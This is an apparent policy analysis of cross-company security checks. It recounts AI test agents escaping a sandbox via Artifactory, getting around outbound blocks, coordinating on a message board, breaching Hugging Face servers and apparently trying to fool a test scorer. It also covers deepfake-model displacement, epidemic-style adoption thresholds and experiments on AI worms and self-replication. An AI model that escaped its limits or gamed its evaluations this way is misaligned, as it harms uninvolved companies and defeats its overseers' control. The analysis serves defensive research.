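The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved incoming and outgoing checks at several companies. It began when OpenAI ran AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through OpenAI's installation of Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. The limits on what the agents could reach were OpenAI's outgoing check.

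OpenAI had several warnings that the check was weak. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent exchanging messages with others through Artifactory, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

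On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI investigated the next day, found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and took it offline. OpenAI then cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the flaw they had used. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. The leaders handling the response did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or how much it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

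By the next day agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. OpenAI had repaired one flaw, but on 9 July an agent that ran into the company's block on outbound connections got around it through another flaw in Artifactory.

OpenAI deliberately left its stronger outgoing checks for customers out of these tests to see what the models could do without them. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it found that the instructions and software it uses for its coding product could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results come from OpenAI's own reruns, but they suggest that a check on everything customers do can miss the provider's own research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)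 noted that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### The break-in and who detected it

About 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, so the account of the June alert comes only from OpenAI.

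On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base for further attacks. The next day an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 servers.

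OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Either way, their goal had little to do with Hugging Face's users. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five were apparently connected to this test or a similar one.

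Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security signals. The system identified the attack by connecting several of these signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This was difficult because the agents tried so many things. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday 13 July. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not reliably happened over the weekend.

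The attack had already weakened by then. METR found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It suspects an outside process shut them down, but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face deserves credit for ending the intrusion, but not for all of the earlier drop in activity.

### Who warned whom

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the break-in, but OpenAI did not recognise them from the announcement.

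On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its internal systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. (Nanos and colleagues date this to the 19th.) Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and its records contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory installation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked out from a talk OpenAI gave in August that this was how the company learned it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

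OpenAI's warning helped explain the attack but came too late to prevent any of it. According to the company's first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of those services in late July.

### Whether anyone outside was protected

The incident largely supports the distinction between incoming and outgoing checks. When OpenAI's outgoing check failed, most of the harm fell on companies that had no part in the test. Modal told OpenAI that nobody had breached the barriers between Modal's customers. Those barriers kept the agents away from the other customers but didn't stop them from using the captured application to attack Hugging Face.

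A check Hugging Face ran on incoming requests made another company's machines more useful to the agents. METR found that Hugging Face had rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and that the agents looked for ways around this. OpenAI told METR that the application on Modal was useful when Hugging Face blocked direct access. The agents had taken over the application a day earlier, so the block did not cause that break-in, but it gave them a reason to keep using it.

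The agents' persistence also shows that added difficulty may do little to deter AI, even where a human gang might have moved on to something easier. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up on a task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join in when OpenAI let them spend more effort.

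Hugging Face's detection was an incoming check that mainly protected Hugging Face and its users. It could have protected many more people if the agents had wanted to tamper with the models Hugging Face distributes. They proposed a change to one of its private code repositories, but the change never went into use, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. The agents were looking for information about a test, so there is little reason to think the lockout prevented a wider attack on people who download models.

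The clearest case of one company's check protecting somebody else came on 13 July, when Hugging Face was locking the agents out and contacted Modal to get them removed from the captured application. This helped a Modal customer and anyone the agents might have attacked from there next. It worked because Hugging Face knew where the attack was coming from and Modal could act. Hugging Face was also defending itself, which gave it a reason to contact Modal that a company with nothing at stake would lack.

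JFrog's repair probably reached the most people. OpenAI's agents had found flaws in software that many other companies use, and OpenAI's reports let JFrog fix them for customers who had no involvement in ExploitGym. The number of attacks this prevented is unknown.

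## When refused users and removed models move to another provider

Displacement is the movement of blocked activity to a provider that does not block it. It is full if all the blocked activity moves, and partial if some of the people responsible give up instead. The larger the share that moves, the less a check reduces total harm. Even when total harm falls, some people can end up worse off.

### A hundred attacks

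Suppose criminals attack the customers of cloud companies 100 times a year, with 50 attacks on customers of adopters and 50 on customers of non-adopters. The adopters then introduce a check that blocks 40 of the attacks on their customers. The attackers behind 10 of those give up, and the attackers behind the other 30 attack customers of non-adopters instead.

| Attacks a year | Before the check | None of the 40 move | 30 move | All 40 move |
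|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adopters' customers | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On non-adopters' customers | 50 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

When 30 move, total harm falls from 100 to 90, but harm to non-adopters' customers rises from 50 to 80. Their spillover protection is 50 − 80, or −30, so they are worse off than if nobody had adopted the check.

Now suppose the criminals rent machines from the same cloud companies and use them to attack random members of the public. Initially, half of the attacks come from adopters' machines and half from non-adopters'. The check again blocks 40 attacks, but the criminals carry out 30 of them from non-adopters' machines instead. The total again falls to 90. Because the victims have no connection to either group of companies, everyone's risk falls by the same 10%, and spillover protection for the public is +10.

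In both versions:

total harm afterwards = total harm before − blocked attacks × (1 − share of blocked attacks that move)

Most outgoing checks, such as KYC and rules on models, give the public some benefit unless all the refused users and removed models move to another provider. Incoming checks, such as better isolation, can send intruders looking for a cloud with weaker barriers, and non-adopters' customers are worse off if any intruders move.

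To measure what share of activity moves to another provider, researchers need to know how much there was everywhere before and after the check, and how much there would have been without it. They have come closer to measuring this for car theft, spam and domain registration than for AI. The AI evidence is mostly cases of refused users or removed models turning up at a second provider. These cases show that some activity moves, but not the net effect on total harm.

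### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Until 2025 Civitai was the main public source of models that imitate real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. They also labelled by hand 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found that 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face imitated an identifiable person. About 96% of the people imitated were women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 Civitai files and flagged 33,804 as made to copy a real person's likeness.

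Civitai's rules prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could produce them, provided the sample pictures were not explicit. After payment companies put pressure on the site, it banned several kinds of sexual content in April 2025 and made material showing real people harder to find and earn money from, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people altogether. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected this to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

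Users saved copies of the models in the short time Civitai gave uploaders before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a group with hundreds of members on the chat service Discord, some of whom shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted, and 404 Media used it to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

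That is about a tenth of the deleted models, but the share that survived may be higher, because the count includes only copies that one reporter found on one host. Many users had gone to Tensor.Art, a similar site that let them import models from Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art said that it too would restrict pornography and models of celebrities, and it switched off the import feature. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) quotes the company blaming credit card organisations and regulators. Some models that users had moved to avoid one host's rules therefore became subject to another host's restrictions within about two months.

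Hugging Face's rule against sexual content made without consent did little to keep the copied models out. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. The uploaders had given them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so visitors to the page couldn't tell whom a model imitated.

The files were easier to recognise. Civitai identifies each one by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which stays the same if somebody renames the file. 404 Media used these hashes, along with names and old links, to find the copies. With the same hashes, Hugging Face could have blocked identical files when users uploaded them, although even a small change to a file gives it a new hash.

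This evidence shows movement to other providers, but the amount is uncertain. Nobody counted the sexual deepfakes made with these models before and after the ban. The number of surviving models is a poor substitute for that count, because one model may produce many pictures and another none.

### The Monet study

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked at a wider range of image models on eight hosts. They use "Monet" to mean a model that its developer advertises for a harmful service. They searched the hosts for 99 keywords, used a language model to classify the results by their descriptions, and counted 23,947 Monets dating from October 2022 to May 2026. When they checked 500 classifications by hand, 90% were right.

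"Harmful" here means anything that at least one of seven large hosts prohibits or restricts. About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude pictures and 38% infringed intellectual property, such as by copying a cartoon character (a model can be in both groups). Only 935 imitated real people. The study is therefore better evidence of how forbidden files spread than of how many victims they have.

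Much of the spread goes through CivArchive, an index of models from other sites that publishes no content rules of its own. It listed 8,318 Monets, all copied from elsewhere. For 2,099 of them, it linked to duplicate files on Hugging Face. The links led to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 files each, and four-fifths had no description or a blank one. A few hundred volunteers can evidently keep a large collection available, but Hugging Face could remove much of it by acting against their accounts.

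Civitai had already removed the originals of 997 of CivArchive's entries, or 12%. Most of the rest were spare copies of models that their original hosts still carried. These don't count as displacement, but they make it easier later because a copy is already in place if the original host changes its rules. Calculating a displacement rate from the 997 would also require the total number of models Civitai removed, including those nobody saved.

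Wang and colleagues also report a sudden mass migration from Civitai to CivArchive. Of the Monets created in April 2025, 62% were on CivArchive, and most of those had arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The researchers suggest the new rules influenced developers' choice of host. But CivArchive is an index that copies other sites, so thousands of entries on one day could also have come from a single bulk import. Developers don't seem to have left Civitai in large numbers, since they posted 451 new Monets there in April and 446 in May.

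### After MrDeepfakes closed

The closest thing to a measured net effect comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes. The site opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently stopped serving it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

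Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, asked whether the closure and the vote had reduced activity or moved it elsewhere. They counted weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed sites from November 2024 to September 2025, and estimated the effect using a method called synthetic control. For each section where people shared or requested deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a comparison that had followed a similar trend before the vote, then measured the gap between the two afterwards.

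On Website A, the deepfake section had 737 more posts a week and 111 more new contributors than the comparison. On Website B, the section for AI-generated pictures had 103 more posts and 11 more new contributors. Two related sections there showed no significant change. A 4chan board for requests had 3,294 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone, usually a private person such as a classmate or co-worker.

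Displacement can hardly explain increases this large, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity around. They report 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The rise on Website A alone is more than five times that. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier than its average, most of the extra posts must have come from somewhere else.

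Deepfakes may have been becoming more popular anyway as the tools improved, and a comparison with other kinds of pornography would not remove that growth. The timing also complicates the results. Posting on Website A began to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, before the vote and the closure, perhaps because users expected the law or because of a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for eleven days in late April. The 4chan comparison included only ten boards, too few for its result to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

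Unlike the Civitai evidence, the study has a baseline, but it measures only the sites that might have received displaced users. A full net effect would also subtract the 134 posts a week that ended with MrDeepfakes, which would still leave a large increase. The study gives no sign that overall activity fell, but it can't show how many of MrDeepfakes' users moved and how many stopped.

### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

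The largest known case of displacement in AI computing involved companies acting legally. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for national security reasons. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, advanced language models increasingly have capabilities that matter for national security, and they need large clusters of chips designed by a few US companies. But the controls applied to sales, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that they did not stop users in a restricted country from using chips in a data centre elsewhere.

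Some early moves were improvised. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre and apparently broke no law.

By November 2025, Alibaba and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Its sources said this offshore training had increased steadily since April, when the US moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. This complied with US export controls because President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era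 rule that would have closed this loophole. Ansari notes that other proposed rules have also sought to cover cloud access.

ByteDance later planned a much larger project with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, with hardware likely to cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The US did not allow exports of these chips to China, but an Nvidia spokesman said the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

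The controls were meant to limit China's access to advanced computing, so the total amount Chinese companies can use matters much more than who owns the building it is in. Reports of leases don't give that total, or an estimate of what it would have been without the controls. Not all of the renting was displacement, either. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and wanted some of the Malaysian chips to serve customers abroad, so it might have rented some there even without the controls.

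Renting was only one of several responses. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the controls took effect. The Decoder, citing a report in The Information, adds that DeepSeek also used thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Other companies increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models. These responses differ in their national-security implications because a company renting out chips in Malaysia can end the lease, while smuggled chips have no lease to end.

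### What makes moving harder

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards help even when only some companies adopt them. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one company's caution is pointless if others offer the same thing. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them will give up if the tools become harder to find or use.

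Kamachee and colleagues' main numerical example shows how hard it is to tell whether users gave up or moved to another model. Stability AI removed adult material from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022. In their counts of models on Civitai, only 186 based on version 2 had tags for sexual or other adult content, compared with 37,075 based on version 1 and 19,015 based on SDXL, a later version. They see this as a success for filtering, and the low count does suggest that version 2 was harder to misuse. But version 1 was still available, and forum users they quote dismissed version 2 because it was bad at sexual content, so the counts may mostly reflect people choosing a different version.

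The effort needed to switch providers varies a great deal. Batch-uploading software made it easy to copy thousands of models to Hugging Face, and Tensor.Art's import feature also made copying easy until the site turned it off. Moving the training of a language model takes more effort, as it did for the engineers with the hard drives. Chinese technology companies are also not allowed to take private data out of the country, so a model customised on the private data of a client in China has to be trained there.

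An uploader who moves can also lose an audience. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its users could offer payment for a model or picture they wanted, a system that comparable sites lacked. Ghosh and colleagues studied 4,847 of these requests from before the ban and found that 84% had led to an award and 323 had asked for deepfakes of real people. A model listed on Hugging Face as "Test model" has no such market, and people who search there for the actress it imitates will not find it.

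CivArchive gives users another way to search, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. Its Monets averaged about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai. However, CivArchive gets its entries from other sites, and its count may include downloads from those sites.

Losing an audience matters less to someone who wants pictures of one particular classmate. Hawkins and colleagues found that people can make a deepfake model from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a good home computer. No host can stop someone who does this instead of downloading a model from Civitai.

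Scarce capacity can slow displacement among GPU renters, because a refused customer can't move to a full cloud without outbidding someone. This protection may not last if refused customers have enough money. Investors set up Aolani Cloud in late 2023, and by February 2025 it was leasing Nvidia servers to ByteDance. Chinese demand fuelled a data-centre boom in Singapore and Malaysia. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

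The need for a very large cluster is probably the strongest limit on moving to another provider, because few companies can supply one and a deal worth billions of dollars is hard to keep secret. ByteDance needed only one of those companies to accept it as a customer, but if all of them applied the same check, a customer they refused would have almost no other supplier to turn to.

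## Whether there is a critical share of adopters

If enough providers ran the same check, it might prevent a harm even if a few providers didn't run it. The critical adoption fraction is the level of coverage above which a harm can no longer spread or be carried out, even against non-adopters. It differs from the adoption tipping point, above which adopting the check is in the remaining providers' own interest.

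Only some harms have a critical share of adopters. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can die out while some machines are still unprotected, much as measles can. An extortion gang that wants sixteen GPUs needs only one careless provider, so it can succeed even when nearly every provider is careful. A training run on tens of thousands of chips becomes impossible once non-adopters have too few chips left to rent.

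### Harm that spreads from host to host

In epidemiology, R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Here a host is a computer that an attacker could take over, and R0 is the average number of other hosts that each compromised host compromises when no provider runs the check. If R0 is 5, one compromised host leads to five more, and those lead to 25. If R0 is below 1, each round of compromises is smaller on average than the last, and the spread dies out.

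Suppose adopters run a fraction a of all hosts. Their check blocks a fraction e_in of the attacks that would otherwise capture their hosts, and a fraction e_out of the attacks that their captured hosts would otherwise make on others.

An attack that lands on a non-adopter's host meets no check. An attack that lands on an adopter's host succeeds with probability 1 − e_in, and the captured host can then make only 1 − e_out of the usual attacks. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the new average:

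R = R0 × [(1 − a) + a × (1 − e_in) × (1 − e_out)]

The spread dies out when R is below 1, which happens when:

a > (1 − 1/R0) ÷ [1 − (1 − e_in) × (1 − e_out)]

If R0 is 5 and a check blocks 70% of incoming attacks but no outgoing ones, the formula gives 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or 114%, so no share of adopters is enough. Even if every provider adopted the check, each compromised host would still compromise 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others. If the check also blocks 70% of outgoing attacks, the formula gives 0.8 ÷ 0.91, or about 88%.

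| R0 | Share needed if the check blocks 70% of incoming attacks | Share needed if it also blocks 70% of outgoing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 71% | 55% |
| 5 | No share is enough | 88% |
| 10 | No share is enough | 99% |
| 20 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

Near the threshold, a small change in adoption can make a large difference to people who have no protection. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, used an earlier version of Lelarge's network model. In his example with ten neighbours on average and a 50% chance of catching the attack, R0 is 5. If protection is perfect, their equations give these results:

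| Share of agents with protection | Chance that an unprotected agent suffers a loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 2% |

The formula gives a threshold of 80% for perfect protection. Raising the protected share of the network from zero to half helps the unprotected by only 10 percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 80% helps them by 45. The weaker protection in Lelarge's example has a threshold of 100%, which is why unprotected agents gained so little from it.

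### Uneven networks

The formula assumes random mixing, meaning that a compromised host is equally likely to attack any other host. Real networks are uneven, which can greatly lower the threshold or remove it.

Whether adoption stops an attack from spreading can depend on which hosts adopt the check, not just how many. Suppose a tenth of hosts have ten times as many links as the rest, and R0 is still 5. These hosts account for about 92% of the spread because attacks reach them more easily and they pass attacks on to more hosts. If only that 10% adopt the two-way check, R falls to about 0.8 and the spread dies out. If only the other 90% adopt it, R is still about 4.6 and the attack keeps spreading.

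The providers that choose to adopt may not be the ones whose adoption best protects others. *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (La, 2015) models organisations that protect themselves only when it is in their own interest. Those with the most links protect themselves because their neighbours expose them to more attacks. As the average number of links rises, more organisations protect themselves, but in many of La's numerical cases the chance that one infection reaches a large part of the network also rises. La suspects that organisations with a middling number of links start relying on the protection of others, and that infections then spread easily through them. The model works with average behaviour and assumes few closed loops among neighbours, so it may not fit tightly clustered networks.

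Cloud networks are probably clustered, since machines at one provider often share storage, login systems and control software. Suppose 60% of a compromised host's successful attacks hit other machines at the same provider. With an R0 of 5, each compromised host at a non-adopter infects three more there, whatever other providers do. The spread continues until that cloud has few vulnerable machines left. Adopters can keep the worm out of their own systems, but their checks give the non-adopter's customers no herd immunity once the worm is inside that cloud.

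### Attackers who adapt

The formula also assumes that an attacker's chance of getting past a check never changes. This assumption fit older worms fairly well. WannaCry, which disrupted the UK's National Health Service in 2017, had a fixed set of ways to break in, and a machine with the right patch was safe from it.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. When one approach fails, it can try another. In tests, it used published security notices to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. A provider that installs fixes once a month could be open to such a worm for weeks after each notice, and most of the neoclouds in the SemiAnalysis tests installed fixes monthly at best.

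Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If an agent attacks an adopter's host five times, with an independent 30% chance each time, it has an 83% chance of getting in, so an e_in of 70% shrinks to 17%. R is then about 1.25 even at full adoption with the outgoing check, so no share of adopters is enough. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a host without a usable flaw stays closed however often an agent tries. But Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes worm researchers who attribute their worm's resilience to many copies working at once, even though each attempt is fragile.

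Agents may also learn which providers to avoid. If they could recognise adopters and skip them, they would attack only non-adopters, and R would stay at 5 until the non-adopters ran out of vulnerable hosts. At 88% adoption, where random attacks would die out, targeted attacks would still spread through most of the other 12%.

### What experiments show about R0

No one has measured R0 for AI agents spreading between cloud providers. Experiments have measured parts of the process, under conditions that mostly favour the attacker.

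Guan and colleagues planted common flaws in 33 machines on an isolated network, including servers, office computers and household devices, and released their worm there 15 times. After seven days, it had taken control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The worm ran its own copy of the model on each captured machine with a GPU, and machines without one sent their queries to a captured GPU. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations, and the average was about five.

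If each generation had been larger than the last by the same factor, 20 machines in five generations would mean a factor of about 1.5, which is a very rough guide to R0. Having only 33 possible targets lowered this estimate, but the presence of a flaw to find in every target raised it. The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding, and nobody was trying to stop it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a server with a GPU and set up a working copy of a model there. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, though it was copying an open-weight model, not itself. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%.

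R0 is the success rate per target multiplied by the number of targets each copy tries before someone shuts it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy must try three targets to produce one new copy on average. At 6%, the rate for a larger Qwen model at the third step of a chain, it must try about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant, which Air and colleagues cite. A copy would therefore have time for many attempts if it could find enough targets.

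Finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle. Air and colleagues gave the agent the address of each target, and they note that few servers on the open internet have a suitable GPU. Each test server had one easily exploited flaw, no intrusion detection and a login that the agent could steal. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that a company with even moderate monitoring would look far less vulnerable.

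In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, which the researchers had rented from the cloud companies HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help after the first instruction. The run shows that a worm can cross from one provider to another. But the researchers had put the flaws on their rented machines themselves, so the run isn't evidence of how well those companies protect other customers' machines.

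### Spread among agents and household devices

An attack can also spread between AI agents without taking over the machines they run on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured an attack that moves from one agent's memory to another's. Early in each run, an infected agent infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. A check that blocked 70% of incoming infections would need to cover between 33% and 75% of agents to stop the spread. The estimates come from three runs per model, with at most 30 early infections each, and in one case a single agent infected 19 others. Most agents infected few or none, so a check on the most active ones could reduce the spread much more than its coverage suggests.

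*AgentWorm* (2026) assumed that each agent has five contacts and multiplied by measured success rates of 40% to 84%, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per agent in a single round of contacts. If an infected agent has only a 5% chance of being cleaned in each round, it goes on infecting others for many rounds, and *AgentWorm* puts R0 at 21 to 32. At that level, even the two-way check in the table would fail at full adoption.

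How fast providers clean up therefore matters as much as how many attacks they block. A provider that finds a compromised host in one day instead of ten cuts the attacks that host can make by about 90%, which corresponds to an e_out of 0.9 in the formula.

AI models could sometimes spread without using cloud companies. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap internet-connected hardware for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got itself running on eight of nine types of device. In simplified tests, the larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle of breaking in, copying itself and starting again. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to be able to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They estimated that a population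 of self-replicating models might take days to double, and noted that nobody could switch it off from one place.

Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments do not show self-replication. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the research, says the complete cycle also took place on imitation Android devices whose debugging connection required no password. If the threat becomes real, checks at cloud companies would cover almost none of the hosts, so even full adoption among providers would be little different from no adoption.

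Other agents could copy themselves without moving a model. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* points out that text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define an agent built with a framework like OpenClaw. Such an agent can copy the files to any cheap server and keep using a model that a company runs. That company sees the requests and can close the account. For such agents, account checks at companies that sell access to models matter more than the security of GPU clouds, although an agent could switch to another company that sells the same model.

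### Would rogue agents seize a neocloud?

In September 2026, Sutskever warned that rogue agents would try to take over a neocloud because neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity," as quoted by Asianet Newsable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

Part of what Sutskever describes has already happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to distinguish agents that break into other systems or out of their own from agents that escape completely. Sourbut says both kinds of breach have occurred, but calls complete escape hypothetical, though perhaps near.

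The spreading model describes only the second half of the scenario. In the first half, the agents have to capture one neocloud, and they can choose which. Suppose each of the 323 companies that SemiAnalysis tracks had a 99% chance of withstanding a determined attack, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would withstand it is 0.99 to the power of 323, or about 4%. Even with security this good, the agents would have about a 96% chance of breaking into at least one company if they had time to attack them all.

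What the agents gain depends on which provider they break into. Most companies on that list are tiny, and a cloud with a few hundred GPUs would run far fewer copies of the agents than CoreWeave's. Better security at the largest neoclouds would therefore limit the damage even if the agents captured a small one. CoreWeave says it builds access controls, encryption and network controls into its cloud, and Nebius has brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. These measures protect outsiders mainly by keeping the agents out of large clouds.

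The agents could attack others from the captured cloud, which makes R0 and the two-way check relevant. Air and colleagues' experiment suggests that copying an open-weight model to the next GPU server is feasible when that server is badly protected. A rogue copy of one of the most advanced models would face more obstacles, because it would first have to steal or recreate its own model file and then find enough suitable hardware to run it.

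Agents could instead try to rent machines. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian account of reporting by TechCrunch, notes that renting usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. Models in RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running for long. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could slow replication as well as ordinary crime, at least until an agent finds a person willing to open the account.

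Agents may not try a neocloud first, either. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. If Gray is right, a campaign to improve security at neoclouds would not cover some of the hosts most attractive to agents.

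### A customer who tries ten companies

A refused customer applies to one company after another until one accepts him, rather than spreading as an infection does. Suppose 90% of companies have adopted know-your-customer (KYC) checks, each adopter detects a bad customer 90% of the time, and a bad customer applies to ten companies at random.

On each try, the chance of a refusal is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because he has to meet an adopter and the adopter has to detect him. The chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.81^10, or about 12%, so he has about an 88% chance of getting in within ten tries.

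If adopters share their refusals, then once one has detected him, all the others turn him away. His first application still fails with probability 0.81. If it does, only a non-adopter will take him, so each of the other nine fails with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten fail is 0.81 × 0.9^9, or about 31%, so he gets in about 69% of the time.

At full adoption without sharing, the chance that all ten companies refuse him is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so he gets in about 65% of the time. With sharing, a refusal by the first company he applies to counts everywhere, so he gets in 10% of the time.

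| Share of companies that adopt | Gets in within ten tries, no sharing | Gets in within ten tries, refusals shared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
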